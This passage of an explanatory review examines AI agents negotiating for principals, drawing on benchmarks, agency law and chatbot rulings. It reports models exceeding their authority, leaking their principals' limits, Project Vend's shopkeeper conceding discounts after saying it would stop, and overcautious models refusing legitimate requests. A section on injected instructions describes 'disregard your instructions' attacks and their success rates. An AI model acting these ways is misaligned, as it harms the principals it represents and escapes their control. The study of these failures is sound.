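Liu's study is a single-author preprint, and he tested no frontier commercial models. The largest model had 120 billion parameters. Extended reasoning was off or low, and in Liang and Xu's supply contracts, the two models without it made nearly all the loss-making deals. Liu's figures describe models that a firm might run cheaply on its own machines and probably overstate how often a stronger model with full reasoning would skip the question.

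In Google's Gemma 4 family, larger models may be better at staying within their authority. The breach rate was 23% for the smallest model, then 15%, 9%, 10% and 7% as the models got larger. With only five models, this correlation could still be due to chance (p = 0.083), and the pattern was weaker in the Qwen3.5 family.

The scenarios are synthetic and in English, each model was run on them once, and nobody checked the disclosure detectors by hand. The simulated principal also always replies, so the benchmark does not test whether a model goes ahead without approval when, for example, Buyer A wants an answer while the owner is asleep.

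The averages also cover seven kinds of counterpart. The breach rate was 16 points higher when the counterpart's message contained a hidden instruction than when the counterpart was cooperative. Liu tested remedies on one model, Qwen3.5-9B. Extra instructions did not improve its faithful success, but a check written in ordinary code cut its authority breaches from 12% to 2%.

### Commercial models in two related benchmarks

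Two other benchmarks include commercial models, but neither measures unapproved deals. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) describes PrincipalBench, a set of 75 scripted situations in which a model represents one person while talking to another. Li works at Pine AI, which sells an agent that disputes bills by phone.

Several of the situations involve limits other than price. In one, a manager is interested in buying software at $36,000 a year but wants a 30-day security review and will not sign tonight. The vendor offers 20% off for "a signed intent" before midnight. The manager has also forbidden soft commitments of this kind, so a model that signs one to get the discount has exceeded its authority.

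Li and Shi tested 13 models on a core set of 36 situations under three system prompts, and a judging model marked each conversation as harmful if it contained any of several failures. Nine models, including two of Anthropic's Claude models, had harm rates of 19.5% or less. GLM-4.6 had a rate of 46.0%, and the other three had rates between 53.6% and 75.3%.

The three models with the highest harm rates, GPT-5 (71.1%), GPT-5-mini (53.6%) and Qwen3.5-27B (75.3%), failed mainly because they were too cautious. They refused legitimate requests, such as one to pass on a bread recipe that the principal wanted shared. A negotiator this cautious will rarely exceed its authority, but it will also fail to do things it is authorized to do.

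In Liu's benchmark, however, Qwen3.5-27B closed deals in 74% of scenarios, so excessive caution in PrincipalBench doesn't reliably predict refusal to bargain. The results may differ because Liu's models choose from a short list of permitted actions while Li and Shi's converse freely, but the prompts and settings also differ.

PrincipalBench reports how often models revealed their limits, but it has no separate rate for deals past those limits. Its "leaked-private-bound" flag, which records that a model revealed its limit, appeared in 2% of the nine better models' core conversations and in 9% of their conversations about situations written later. Li and Shi report that three judging models agreed perfectly on 60 conversations, but they had chosen conversations with unambiguous verdicts, so the scoring is less certain than that agreement suggests.

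Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench* (May 2026) tests GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. In the marketplace half of the benchmark, the tested model has ten rounds to buy a product from another model. The buyer has a private maximum price, and the seller's opening price is always above it, but there is always a range of prices that suits both sides. The score is the buyer's share of the surplus, so a purchase at the buyer's maximum scores zero.

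Nearly every negotiation ended in a purchase, and all four models scored at or near zero, which means their prices were mostly at or close to the buyer's maximum. A purchase over the maximum also scores zero, and Microsoft doesn't count these separately, so the scores don't show how often the models broke the limit. If the buyer had required approval for even the worst tenth of the price range, most of these purchases would have needed it. Under that rule, a model that bargains this badly would either ask about almost every deal or exceed its authority in most of them.

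In the other half, the model arranges meetings. In one case, GPT-4.1 accepted the first proposed time without checking the user's calendar, and the meeting conflicted with another. Microsoft classifies this as careless process, but the model also made a commitment that the user had given it no reason to make.

### When an unauthorised concession binds the principal

If the model sells the bicycle for $450 without asking, the owner may have to honour the sale. Agency law deals with the same problem when the negotiator is a person. The main American summary of that law is the Restatement (Third) of Agency, written by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. It is not a statute, but courts often follow it.

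The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) distinguishes actual from apparent authority. An agent has actual authority when it reasonably believes, from what the principal has told it, that the principal wants it to take the action. An agent has apparent authority when a third party reasonably believes that it may act for the principal, and that belief can be traced to something the principal said or did. Open Casebook's *Apparent Authority* (2024) explains that both kinds depend on a reasonable belief, held by the agent in the first case and by the third party in the second.

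Suppose that the bicycle listing reads "message my assistant with offers", and that the assistant is a person. The assistant accepts $450 from Buyer A without actual authority, because the owner had written "ask me first". It does not matter that the owner would have approved, since actual authority depends on what the assistant could believe when acting. But Buyer A has seen only the listing, and $450 is an ordinary result of haggling over a $600 bicycle, so the sale would probably bind the owner. The owner could then pursue the assistant for breaking the duty to act only within actual authority.

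An acceptance at $400 would probably bind the owner too. The difference between a reservation value and an authority limit matters a lot to the owner, but Buyer A can't see either number. An acceptance at $4 would not bind the owner, because nobody could reasonably believe the owner had agreed to that price.

If the assistant chats as though it owned the bicycle, the real owner also can't rely on private instructions that gave it less authority than a buyer would reasonably expect. Under the Restatement, withdrawing authority takes effect between owner and assistant once the assistant has notice of it, but does not by itself end apparent authority. The same reasoning suggests that a sale at $440 would bind an owner who had privately raised the floor to $470 ten minutes before.

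An agent seeking the principal's consent to something that would otherwise breach a duty of loyalty has to act in good faith and disclose the material facts. In 27% of negotiations in Liu's benchmark, gpt-oss-20b asked its principal to approve an amount that the counterpart had not offered. The other models did so in at most 7%. Liu doesn't count this as a breach, and it can be harmless when a model is checking in advance what it may propose. It is a problem if the principal approves $450 believing that a buyer has already offered it.

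### Programs and company chatbots

These rules apply to people, not language models. Kleinberger (2011) writes in a textbook on agency that a machine or computer program cannot be an agent, even when it serves as an intermediary. A court could still reach the same result by treating the program as the owner's tool and its acceptance as a message from the owner. The owner would then be worse off than with a human assistant, whom the owner could pursue for the loss.

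The best-known ruling on a company's chatbot, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), was decided on different grounds. In this small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Jake Moffatt had asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that he could apply within 90 days of the ticket being issued, but another page of the website, which the chatbot had linked to, ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets, applied for the reduction and was refused.

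Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told Moffatt. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission" and found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website. He held Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation because it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot's statements accurate, and Moffatt had lost money by reasonably relying on them. Air Canada had to pay $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees.

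The case does not establish that companies must honour their chatbots' promises, although lawyers and journalists often cite it as proof that they must. Rivers made no finding on apparent authority and did not hold that the chatbot had made a contract. The damages were meant to put Moffatt where he would have been without the false statement, and came to the difference between the two fares. If a court treated the bicycle sale in the same way, Buyer A might recover the cost of a wasted journey but not get the bicycle for $450. The chatbot was also describing a policy rather than bargaining over a price.

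Later rulings have differed. In 2026, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm in Germany held a medical practice liable for misstatements by its website's chatbot and rejected the defence that the chatbot was a third party, according to DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026). A court in Hangzhou, China, dismissed a claim by a user to whom a chatbot had promised money. City News Service reports that the court held that a machine cannot express legal intent and that the chatbot's output was not a binding offer from the provider. The user was suing the chatbot's developer, which had warned of inaccuracies. A firm that uses a model to negotiate on its behalf is in a weaker position to argue that the model's output is not a binding offer from the firm.

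A dispute in Toronto comes closer to a case of a chatbot exceeding its authority, though no court ruled on it. Jalopnik's *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer* reports that "Quinn", a chatbot texting for BMW Toronto, offered a customer $27,162.79 for his car. He asked for $28,500, and it replied that the team would consider it. A salesman then phoned to say that Quinn was a chatbot and that the real offer was $20,000.

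The sales manager said that Quinn had authority only to relay employees' offers, and that an employee's miscommunication had led it to treat the customer's loan balance as an offer. The chatbot was right to refer the higher price to its principal, but it had already offered a price that nobody had approved. The dealer honoured the $27,162.79 after the broadcaster CBC asked about it.

The company may be liable even where no contract exists. Mondaq's *Your Chatbot Does Not Need Authority To Create An Obligation* lists misrepresentation, unfair practices and estoppel (a rule that can stop a party from going back on something another party has relied on) as separate grounds for a claim.

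The principal can reduce the risk by telling the counterpart what the model may not do. If the listing states that every sale needs the owner's confirmation, Buyer A has no good reason to think that an acceptance at $450 is final. A notice that only prices under $500 need confirmation would have the same legal effect, but it would disclose the $500 threshold, and a buyer who knows that number has little reason to offer more. The general notice keeps the threshold private, but the owner must then also confirm the $510 sale, which the model could otherwise have closed alone.

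## Pressure from the counterpart

Most of the breach rates so far come from negotiations with an undemanding counterpart. Zhang and colleagues used a program that followed fixed rules, and Liang and Xu's models usually bargained with copies of themselves. A firm whose model negotiates with the public can't choose its counterparts. Some buyers plead, some bluff or lie about the goods, and some repeat the same low number until they get it. A model that keeps to its $420 floor after Buyer A's first message may go below it with these buyers.

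### One seller, five buyers

Bergemann and colleagues varied only the counterpart. Each of five models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and DeepSeek-V3) bought from and sold to all five, including itself. All 25 pairings negotiated over the same 600 listings, for a total of 15,000 negotiations, a third of them no-deal cases. Every model received the same bargaining advice, which recommended aggressive opening offers, precise numbers and pressure tactics.

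Where a deal was possible, every model broke its own limit in less than 1% of negotiations. This is limited evidence of firmness, because a counterpart can win large concessions within the zone of possible agreement before a model reaches its limit. When o3 sold to Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, it took 88.4% of the surplus on average, so Flash bargained very badly without breaking its mandate. By contrast, where no deal is possible, any agreement breaks at least one side's limit.

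Sellers' breach rates in the no-deal cases ranged from 0.00% for o3 to 2.30% for GPT-4.1. Those figures are averages over five buyers. Converting the published rates into counts shows where the breaches happened:

| Seller | All no-deal cases | With o3 as buyer | With the other four buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 23 of 1,000 (2.30%) | 23 of 200 (11.5%) | 0 of 800 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19 of 1,000 (1.90%) | 19 of 200 (9.5%) | 0 of 800 |
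| Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3 together | 13 of 2,000 (0.65%) | 8 of 400 (2.0%) | 5 of 1,600 |
| o3 | 0 of 1,000 | 0 of 200 | 0 of 800 |

Fifty of the 55 breaches happened in negotiations against o3, whose five opponents had an average breach rate of 5.00%. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash never sold below their limits to the other four buyers, but they did so in about one in ten negotiations with o3.

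As a buyer, o3 paid more than its own limit only once in 1,000 no-deal cases, so nearly every deal it made required the seller to drop its price to within o3's limit.

A breach rate therefore depends on both negotiators. GPT-4.1's 2.30% applies to a market where one buyer in five is o3. A firm whose buyers all bargained like o3 should expect breaches in about 11.5% of its no-deal cases (with only 200 trials, anywhere from 8% to 17% is plausible), while one whose buyers resembled the other four should expect almost none. A firm usually can't tell in advance which kind of buyer it will meet.

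Buyers were much harder than sellers to push past their limits. None of the five buyers broke its limit in more than 0.40% of no-deal cases. In Zhu and colleagues' consumer-goods negotiations, however, buyers were usually the weaker side. Neither study is enough to conclude that models are safer in one role.

Bergemann and colleagues attribute the breaches to o3's aggressive opening offers, but their figures fit this explanation poorly. o3's openings were extreme when it was selling and asked for about three times its reservation price, while the other models asked for about twice theirs. The breaches happened when it was buying, and there Gemini 2.5 Pro's first bid cut more from the asking price than o3's did. o3 differed more clearly in how slowly it raised its bids. In negotiations where a deal was possible, it gave up 47% of its remaining room per round, the least of the five buyers,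 while Flash gave up 67%.

Slow concessions may not fully explain why o3 pushed sellers past their limits either. Gemini 2.5 Pro won nearly as much surplus as o3 when buying (44.9% against 47.2%), yet it pushed sellers past their limits at most once in 1,000 no-deal cases. The content of o3's messages, which concession rates don't measure, may also have mattered.

These are 2025 models. With newer ones, sellers would resist pressure better, but buyers would also apply more of it.

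### Three routes past a limit

A counterpart can get a model past its limit in at least three ways. Suppose a buyer wants the bicycle for $400.

- **False facts.** The buyer claims that the frame is cracked. The model lowers its estimate of what the bicycle is worth and concludes that the $420 floor was meant for an undamaged one.
- **Social pressure.** The buyer pleads, threatens to leave or keeps repeating $400. The model's estimate is the same as before, but it becomes more willing to give way.
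- **Injected text.** The buyer's message contains text that poses as an instruction from the owner. Here the model doesn't need persuading, because it treats the text as part of its mandate. This is prompt injection.

Liu's benchmark has seven versions of each situation. The counterpart is cooperative in one and uses a different tactic in each of the other six. The model's instructions are the same in all seven. For four of the tactics, the counterpart also makes concessions on exactly the same schedule as the cooperative one, so any difference in results comes from its words.

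| Tactic | What the counterpart does | Change in breach rate (points) | Change in faithful success (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Hides an instruction in its message | +16 | −12 |
| Low offers | Opens low and concedes slowly | +6 | −7 |
| Extraction | Asks for private information on a pretext | +4 | −3 |
| Stonewalling | Claims that its offer is final | +3 | −9 |
| False urgency | Claims that its offer is about to expire | +1 | 0 |
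| Invented authority | Cites a legal or policy cap that doesn't exist | 0 | +1 |

Injection had by far the largest effect on average and lowered faithful success in all 17 models. False urgency and invented authority had effects too small to distinguish from chance. Low offers, which rely more on numbers than on argument, produced more breaches than either of those tactics. This is consistent with o3's slow concessions in the tournament.

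The breach rate counts disclosures and unapproved deals as well as bad deals, so the table doesn't show the effect on prices alone. Models revealed their limits 3 points more often when the offers were low, which probably accounts for part of the 6-point difference. The counterpart's messages come from templates, so it can't change tactics when a deadline has no effect. The near-zero result for urgency shows that a stock phrase about a deadline doesn't work on these models, but a skilled negotiator who adapts to the replies might do better.

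### Invented defects

The most vivid examples of false facts are from the ChatGPT 3.5 era. In *Negotiating with LLMs*, Schneider, Haag and Chandra Kruse (2023) let visitors to a public event in central Europe haggle with ChatGPT 3.5 over a used car. They instructed the model to maximise the price and negotiate hard, and told it that similar cars sold for $10,000 to $50,000. It opened at $45,000.

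About 60% of the 41 negotiations ended in a deal, at an average price of about $21,700. A quarter of the participants failed to get below $30,000, while about 10% got below $10,000. One paid nothing, and another negotiated a negative price, so the seller owed the buyer money.

One way to lower the price was to invent defects. After a participant complained of rust spots, the model cut its price to $10,000 and called this its final offer, but it dropped to $9,000 after further complaints about winter tyres and torn seats. In another conversation, the buyer claimed to want the car for a holiday in Vietnam, where such cars supposedly sold for very little, and the model eventually agreed to 500,000 đồng, or about $20.83.

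The $10,000 was the bottom of a market range that the participants also knew, not a strict reservation value, and a badly damaged car could reasonably sell for less. The model also had no description of the car to check the complaints against, since the car didn't exist and the model had made up its details during the negotiation. A model with photographs of the bicycle and a written floor of $420 would be much better able to reject the story about the cracked frame.

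Newer models have been tested against more organised dishonesty. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), five models bargained with copies of themselves over groceries such as rice, soap and tinned tuna. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and the small Qwen3.5-9B. In some negotiations both sides knew both reservation prices, and in others one side or both knew only the range from which the other's price came. Each model played 320 negotiations of at most six rounds.

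GPT-5.2 was then given the true prices and rated how credulous the uninformed side had been in each conversation. The scale ran from 0 (ignores the other side's claims) through 2 (evaluates them critically) to 4 (trusts them even against its own interest). Average ratings were between 2.25 and 2.69 when only one side was uninformed, and mostly below 2 when both were. The informed negotiators rarely lied outright but regularly misled. For example, one seller whose limit was $1.29 presented $1.95 as a fair price.

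Misleading the other side brought no profit. In all five models, the uninformed side won more of the surplus than the informed side. An uninformed Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 70% of the surplus as a buyer and 68% as a seller. Miceli-Barone and colleagues suggest that the informed side conceded towards the uninformed side's ambitious opening offers. In one passage, they instead attribute the skewed prices to the uninformed side's credulity, which contradicts these results.

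The ratings are only mildly above neutral, and the judge was one of the five models tested. Because a deal was always possible, this experiment also can't show whether a lie would push a model past its limit. It is still unknown how GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7 would respond to a buyer like o3 when no deal is possible.

False facts can change a model's estimate of what something is worth, which matters most when the mandate leaves the price to the model's judgement. There is little evidence that they change a limit written as a number. A limit that the model has to calculate could be more vulnerable, because a supplier who misstates a delivery cost changes the result without disputing the rule. None of these experiments tested calculated limits.

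### Insistence

In one of Schneider and colleagues' conversations, a buyer wrote that without an airbag the car was worth only its scrap value, and the model offered it for $3,000. The buyer then pasted the same sentence again, and the model cut the price to $2,000. The second message contained no new information, so a new false belief about the car's value can't explain the second cut.

Other participants offered no reasons. One typed only 9000, then 20000, then 15000. The model went from $45,000 to $40,000, then to $35,000 and $30,000, making its last cut even though the participant had just lowered the offer. According to Schneider and colleagues, such repetition often lowered the price a good deal but couldn't push it arbitrarily low. It also failed in some conversations. One model held at $40,000 against offers of about $20,000 until the exchange ended.

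Claude Sonnet 3.7 behaved similarly over a longer period and with real goods when it ran Anthropic's shop for about a month in the first phase of Project Vend. Anthropic reports that employees talked it into issuing numerous discount codes, and that it let many other customers use these to reduce prices it had already quoted. It also gave some items away, from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube. When one employee pointed out that a 25% staff discount made little sense in a shop where 99% of the customers were staff, the model agreed and announced that it would drop discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

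Not all of the losses came from persuasion. The model priced some metal cubes below cost because it had not looked up what they cost. The published part of its instructions told it to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero, but set no minimum price. Each discount was a poor decision but broke no stated limit, so Project Vend is better evidence about a model's willingness to concede than about whether it breaches its limits.

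Anthropic suspects that training as a helpful assistant made the model too willing to grant requests. Bergemann and colleagues similarly blame bad deals in general on training that rewards agreeableness. Both explanations are conjectures, but one detail from the shop is consistent with them. The model refused the same employees when they ordered sensitive items or asked for instructions on making harmful substances. Its training had presumably prepared it to refuse those requests, but assistants don't normally learn to turn down requests for discounts.

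In the second phase, Anthropic gave the shopkeeper a manager, another AI agent that set business goals and approved strategies. The Decoder, a news site that covers AI, reports that direct discounts then fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. Anthropic's partner, Andon Labs, had also improved the shopkeeper's tools after the first phase, so these drops can't be attributed to the manager alone.

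The strongest evidence that insistence alone can push a model past its stated limit comes from a further experiment by Miceli-Barone and colleagues, which involved hardly any rhetoric. They trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, as a seller and rewarded it for the profit it made from an untrained copy of itself. With one of their two training methods, the average sale price ended up above the buyer's reservation price, so the buyer lost money on average even though its prompt gave the limit as a number.

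In each round of that game, both sides named a price, and a sale took place at the midpoint once the buyer's bid was at least as high as the seller's ask. For the midpoint to exceed the buyer's limit, the buyer must have bid above that limit or accepted an ask above it. The trained models' messages remained bland pleasantries, but their offers changed, going past the other side's limit and staying there.

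This buyer was a weak model with its reasoning switched off, so the size of the effect won't carry over to a commercial model with extended reasoning. But the direction of the effect matches the larger tests: Liu's slow, low offers did more damage than his invented deadlines, and o3's sellers gave way to a buyer that conceded little. A firm reading the log can recognise a plea or a suspicious story, but a counterpart that keeps refusing to move looks like any other hard bargainer.

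### Injected instructions

Schneider and colleagues' participants also tried telling the model to disregard its instructions. One who did this and assigned the model a new role got the car for free. The set-up made this unusually easy because the seller's instructions were the first message in an ordinary ChatGPT conversation and the buyers typed their messages into the same box, so nothing marked the instructions as coming from someone else.

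Systems built since then usually keep the principal's instructions in a separate system prompt, as most of the benchmarks do. But the model still receives everything as one text and has to work out which parts it should obey. In Liu's benchmark, the injected text tried to make the model reveal identity details or accept an offer, and between 5% and 57% of the attempts succeeded, depending on the model.

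More capable models were not always more resistant to injected instructions. The smallest Gemma 4 model followed them in 5% of cases and the next smallest in 19%, while the three larger ones did so in 25% to 44%. The smallest model's rate may be low because it is poor at following instructions of any kind. Gemma-4-26B-A4B, the best of Liu's 17 models on his main measure, followed injected instructions in 25% of cases. For nine of the 17 models, another tactic did more harm than injection.

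Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, compared prompt injection with ordinary sales manipulation in a simulated market, where models acting for customers ordered meals or hired contractors through models acting for businesses. One business put manipulative text in its description. The versions included fake awards and certificates, fabricated reviews, frightening claims about competitors, and two strengths of prompt injection. The researchers measured how many of three possible payments went to that business.

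Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected by any of these tactics. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted, usually averaging less than one payment to the manipulative business, but strong injection in the restaurant market raised Flash's average to 1.6. GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, were far easier to manipulate. Injection often sent all their payments to the manipulative business. Fake credentials and invented popularity also worked on the two small models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 come from the same company, so a firm can't infer a model's resistance from its developer.

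Even without manipulation, all the models in the same market strongly favoured whichever business sent its proposal first. They chose it in 60% to 100% of cases, and in most tests they almost never chose the third. A buyer for the bicycle might gain more by replying first than by telling any story about the frame. Bansal and colleagues did not give the customers' models a strict price limit, so neither the manipulation results nor this bias shows how often models would breach one.

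Of the three routes, injected text has the best experimental support, because two separate teams found that it changes what models do and usually works better than persuasion. The evidence on prices is less direct. Liu counts cases where a model obeys an injected instruction to accept an offer only if accepting needed the principal's approval, and combines them with leaks of identity details. We therefore can't use his 16 points to estimate how often an injected message would lead to the bicycle being sold below $420. But if a model hands over a passport number because a stranger's message told it to, there is no obvious reason to expect it to treat an instruction about the price differently.

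## Keeping the limit but losing its value

A model that resists all of these tactics can still earn the bicycle's owner nothing above the $420 floor. If it tells Buyer A the floor, the buyer can offer exactly $420 and keep all of the $130 between the two reservation values.

Such a sale can cost the owner more than a breach of the limit. A sale at $410 breaks the model's mandate and leaves the owner $10 worse off than no sale. A sale at $420 is within the mandate, but the owner loses $100 if Buyer A would otherwise have paid $520.

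### Stating the limit

Sixteen of the 17 models in Liu's benchmark told the counterpart their limit more often than they made a deal past it. The median model stated the limit in 33% of negotiations and broke it in 3%. Seven of the 17 show the range:

| Model | Made a deal past the limit (%) | Stated the limit (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 1 | 2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 3 | 18 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 5 | 33 |
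| Granite-4.2-30B | 1 | 48 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 3 | 74 |
| Nemotron-3.5-30B-A3B | 3 | 80 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 26 | 2 |

Granite-4.2-30B revealed its limit in almost half of its negotiations. Judged only by its deals, it would look like the safest of the 17 models, because it also had the lowest rate of exceeding its authority. Qwen3.5-0.8B is the one exception to the pattern, but its 2% disclosure rate is not a sign of discretion, because it so often went past the limit.

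Models seem to reveal their limits more often on their own than because a counterpart tries to get them. When the counterpart asked for private information on a pretext, models stated their limits only 1 percentage point more often than with a cooperative counterpart. Some of those requests were for other facts, such as a Social Security number, so asking directly about the limit may have a larger effect than this average suggests.

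In one of Liu's examples, an internet provider offered a customer a $140 credit. Gemma-4-26B-A4B, which disclosed less than almost any other model, asked for $165 and added that its client would file a formal complaint unless they agreed "at or above $145". This threat revealed the client's exact limit, which helped only the provider, and the case closed at $145.

Liu's prompt for Ethan's hospital bill protects the inheritance and the pay stubs but doesn't tell the model to keep the price limits secret. A human negotiator would assume the limits are secret, but many of these models evidently don't.

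Unlike Liu's study, *Loyal Agents* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) included two frontier commercial models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Its scenarios cover bargaining, complaints and applications. After the tested model replies, a second model that hasn't seen the private facts tries to reconstruct them from the conversation. A judging model then scores how much of each fact the second model recovered, with each fact weighted from 1 to 3 for severity. If the bicycle owner's private facts are the $420 floor (weight 3) and a dislike of evening visits (weight 1), a reply that gives away only the floor scores 75%.

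The average leakage score was 11% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 19% for GPT-5.5, against 37% to 58% for three small open models. These scores don't measure how often a model revealed a limit, but the stronger models clearly leaked less. They still leaked, however. In one rental negotiation, GPT-5.5 disclosed the user's budget. For the three small models, how much a reply leaked had almost no correlation with how well it advanced the task, so the leaks weren't helping.

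A model can also weaken its principal's position without naming a number. Li and Shi give the example of a car seller's agent that tells a buyer "She seems pretty motivated". In another of their examples, the agent does name a number, drafting a listing at the seller's request that says she is willing to take $12,000. This gives her floor to every buyer before any of them has written to her. Liu's measure of limit disclosure would miss the first example. He separately counts hints about deadlines, eagerness or a lack of alternatives, which appeared in 0% to 13% of negotiations. The counterpart in his study punishes these hints less severely than a stated limit, by conceding at most half of the surplus.

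### What a disclosure costs

Because Liu's counterpart follows fixed rules, he could replay the same negotiation with and without a disclosure. He added one sentence to his careful program's messages that stated the limit, and left its strategy unchanged. Its average share of the available surplus fell from 0.70 to 0.00, and its deal rate fell from 82% to 60%. Liu doesn't explain the lost deals, but the likely reason is that the principal sometimes tightens the limit partway through, while the counterpart keeps offering the old number, which the program can no longer accept.

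He then repeated the test on two language models, Gemma-4-E4B and Qwen3.5-4B, by adding such a sentence to each model's first message. Only the counterpart saw the addition. In the pairs where both versions ended in a deal and the model had not disclosed its limit unprompted, the sentence lowered Gemma's share of the surplus by 0.30 and Qwen's by 0.32. If the best price available for the bicycle were $540, that would be a loss of about $36 to $38 on the sale, compared with $84 for the careful program. The models lost less because they had been winning less of the surplus without the added sentence.

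These are worst-case prices, because Liu's counterpart fully exploits every stated limit. In tests by Miceli-Barone and colleagues, model buyers whose prompts contained the seller's exact reservation price won only 32% to 37% of the surplus. That setup resembles the bicycle sale after a disclosure, and if Buyer A bargained the same way, the owner would still get $80 or more of the $130 surplus.

When both sides knew both prices, the models split the surplus roughly evenly, with sellers taking between 43% and 50%. Disclosure may therefore do little harm between today's language models when they negotiate over groceries worth a few dollars. But the buyers in this experiment read the seller's limit in their instructions rather than hearing it from the seller. A seller that has just called a number its lowest possible price will find it harder to go on asking for more.

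Counterparts can also learn to use a limit they know. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B as a buyer that knew the seller's limit, rewarding it for its share of the surplus. The average price moved in its favour by about 45% of the surplus, which would be $59 on the bicycle. When the same trained buyers didn't know the seller's limit, they moved the price by only 12% to 21%. Part of that difference may be because they had never practised without knowing it. Each training run took at most 192 hours of GPU time, which a company that buys from thousands of suppliers could easily afford. A firm that lets its model state its limits is therefore relying on the other side's negotiators to stay as bad at using them as the untrained ones.

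### Reading the limit from the offers

A negotiator that never mentions its limit can still reveal it through the prices it proposes. The scripted negotiator in Zhang and colleagues' test always moved 30% of the remaining distance to its reservation value. If it sells the bicycle and starts at $600, its next offers are $546.00 and $508.20, which are drops of $54.00 and $37.80.

Each drop is 0.7 times the one before. A buyer who notices this can add up all the drops still to come:

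37.80 × (0.7 + 0.7² + 0.7³ + …) = 37.80 × 0.7 / 0.3 = 88.20

Subtracting $88.20 from $508.20 gives exactly $420, the negotiator's floor. The buyer therefore knows the floor after three offers, even though the negotiator has always kept to its limit.

*Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation* (Rani, 2026) describes the same problem for a buyer. Alice's agent negotiates a health insurance premium with a secret budget of $3,000, and offers $2,600, $2,850 and $2,950. The offers rise by $250 and then $100, and if the increases keep shrinking in that proportion, the offers approach about $3,017. Her agent follows no exact formula, but the insurer can still estimate her budget to within $17.

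To measure the leak, Rani simulated 3,000 negotiations with budgets between $2,000 and $8,000 and trained three kinds of prediction program to infer the budget from the record. The programs came within about $300 of the budget in 82% to 83% of cases, compared with about 10% for always guessing the middle of the range.

The 82% figure overstates the danger within a single negotiation. The simulated talks lasted up to three rounds, and the formula sets the third offer equal to the budget, so in talks that reach the third round the attacker can read the budget directly from that offer. The attacker also sees the agreed price, so the deal is already done by the time it infers the budget. The inference would mainly help an insurer that expects to negotiate with Alice again next year.

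To remedy this, Rani adds random amounts to the offers, larger in the early rounds, without ever exceeding the budget. This cut the attackers' accuracy to between 33% and 40%. An attacker that adapted to the noise did only slightly better than one that didn't (34.1% against 32.5%). The agreement rate fell from 97.0% to 90.4%, and the talks took longer. The deals also became slightly worse for Alice, because the agreed premium rose from 0.890 to 0.908 of her private limit. Rani reports this rise as a slight gain in deal quality.

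The offers in this simulation come from a formula. There is less evidence about language models, but it points the same way. In Liang and Xu's supply contracts, high-demand buyers who opened the talks made different first offers from low-demand buyers, so a seller who had seen enough of these openings could often tell which type it was facing. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) blocks this signal in training. A seller model bargains with three buyers whose budgets it can't see, and software sets every buyer's opening offer at 25% to 30% of the list price, whatever the budget, so that the seller can't pick out the richest buyer in the first turn. A principal could do the same, since an opening offer that doesn't depend on the limit can't reveal it, although later offers still can.

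### When the limit becomes the target

A model can drift towards its limit even when its counterpart doesn't know what the limit is. Zhu and colleagues told every buyer to get the lowest possible price within its budget, but buyers with larger budgets got smaller discounts. The gap between the highest and lowest average discount was nearly 9 percentage points. They report that buyers whose budgets were at or above the list price tended to accept the seller's price as soon as it fell below the budget.

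The budgets themselves account for some of that 9-point gap. The Camry's mid budget of $24,295.50 is 10% below its list price, so a buyer that keeps to it gets at least 10% off or buys nothing. A buyer with the full list price to spend can settle for 2% off. Discounts would therefore shrink as budgets grew even if every buyer bargained equally hard.

Overpayment is better evidence, because nothing forces a buyer to pay more than the list price, yet some buyers with the high budget did. In the conversations that Zhu and colleagues examined, the seller often asked for the budget early on, the buyer revealed it, and the seller then based its price on that number. For example, a Camry buyer that reveals a budget of $32,394 might accept a price of $30,000, which is well within budget but $3,005 above list. The buyers' instructions said not to reveal the budget "unless necessary", but some models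 apparently treated a polite request as enough reason to reveal it.

GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5 and the two Qwen2.5 models sometimes paid more than the list price. The DeepSeek models, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini never did. Yet GPT-4o-mini broke its budget least often of the nine, so a principal choosing a buyer by that measure would have picked a model that sometimes overpays.

Microsoft's marketplace results fit the same pattern, but they don't show whether the models disclosed their maximum prices or just stopped bargaining once an offer was below the maximum.

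### Breach or poor bargaining

The agents stayed within their limits in every case above, so whether they failed to keep to the mandate depends on what else it says. An agent that states its floor breaks its duty of confidentiality, even if the mandate doesn't mention secrecy. Zhu and colleagues' buyers had an instruction about disclosure, but the words "unless necessary" left the decision to the model. Paying $30,000 for a $26,995 car ignores the instruction to get the lowest possible price, which sets a goal without a threshold.

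These distinctions matter because ordinary software can enforce a threshold far more easily than a goal. An outside check that compares each binding action with the mandate would pass the $420 sale. It would also pass the offers of $546.00 and $508.20, because each is allowed and only their sequence reveals the floor. To catch a negotiator stating its limit, the check would also have to read the messages.

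The bicycle's ask-first band gives some protection because the model has to bring a $420 offer to the owner, who can refuse it. But the owner sees a buyer who won't go above $420 and has no reason to suspect that the number came from the model, unless the request for approval includes the conversation. Liu's simulated principal never refuses such an offer, so his benchmark can't show how often a real owner would notice.

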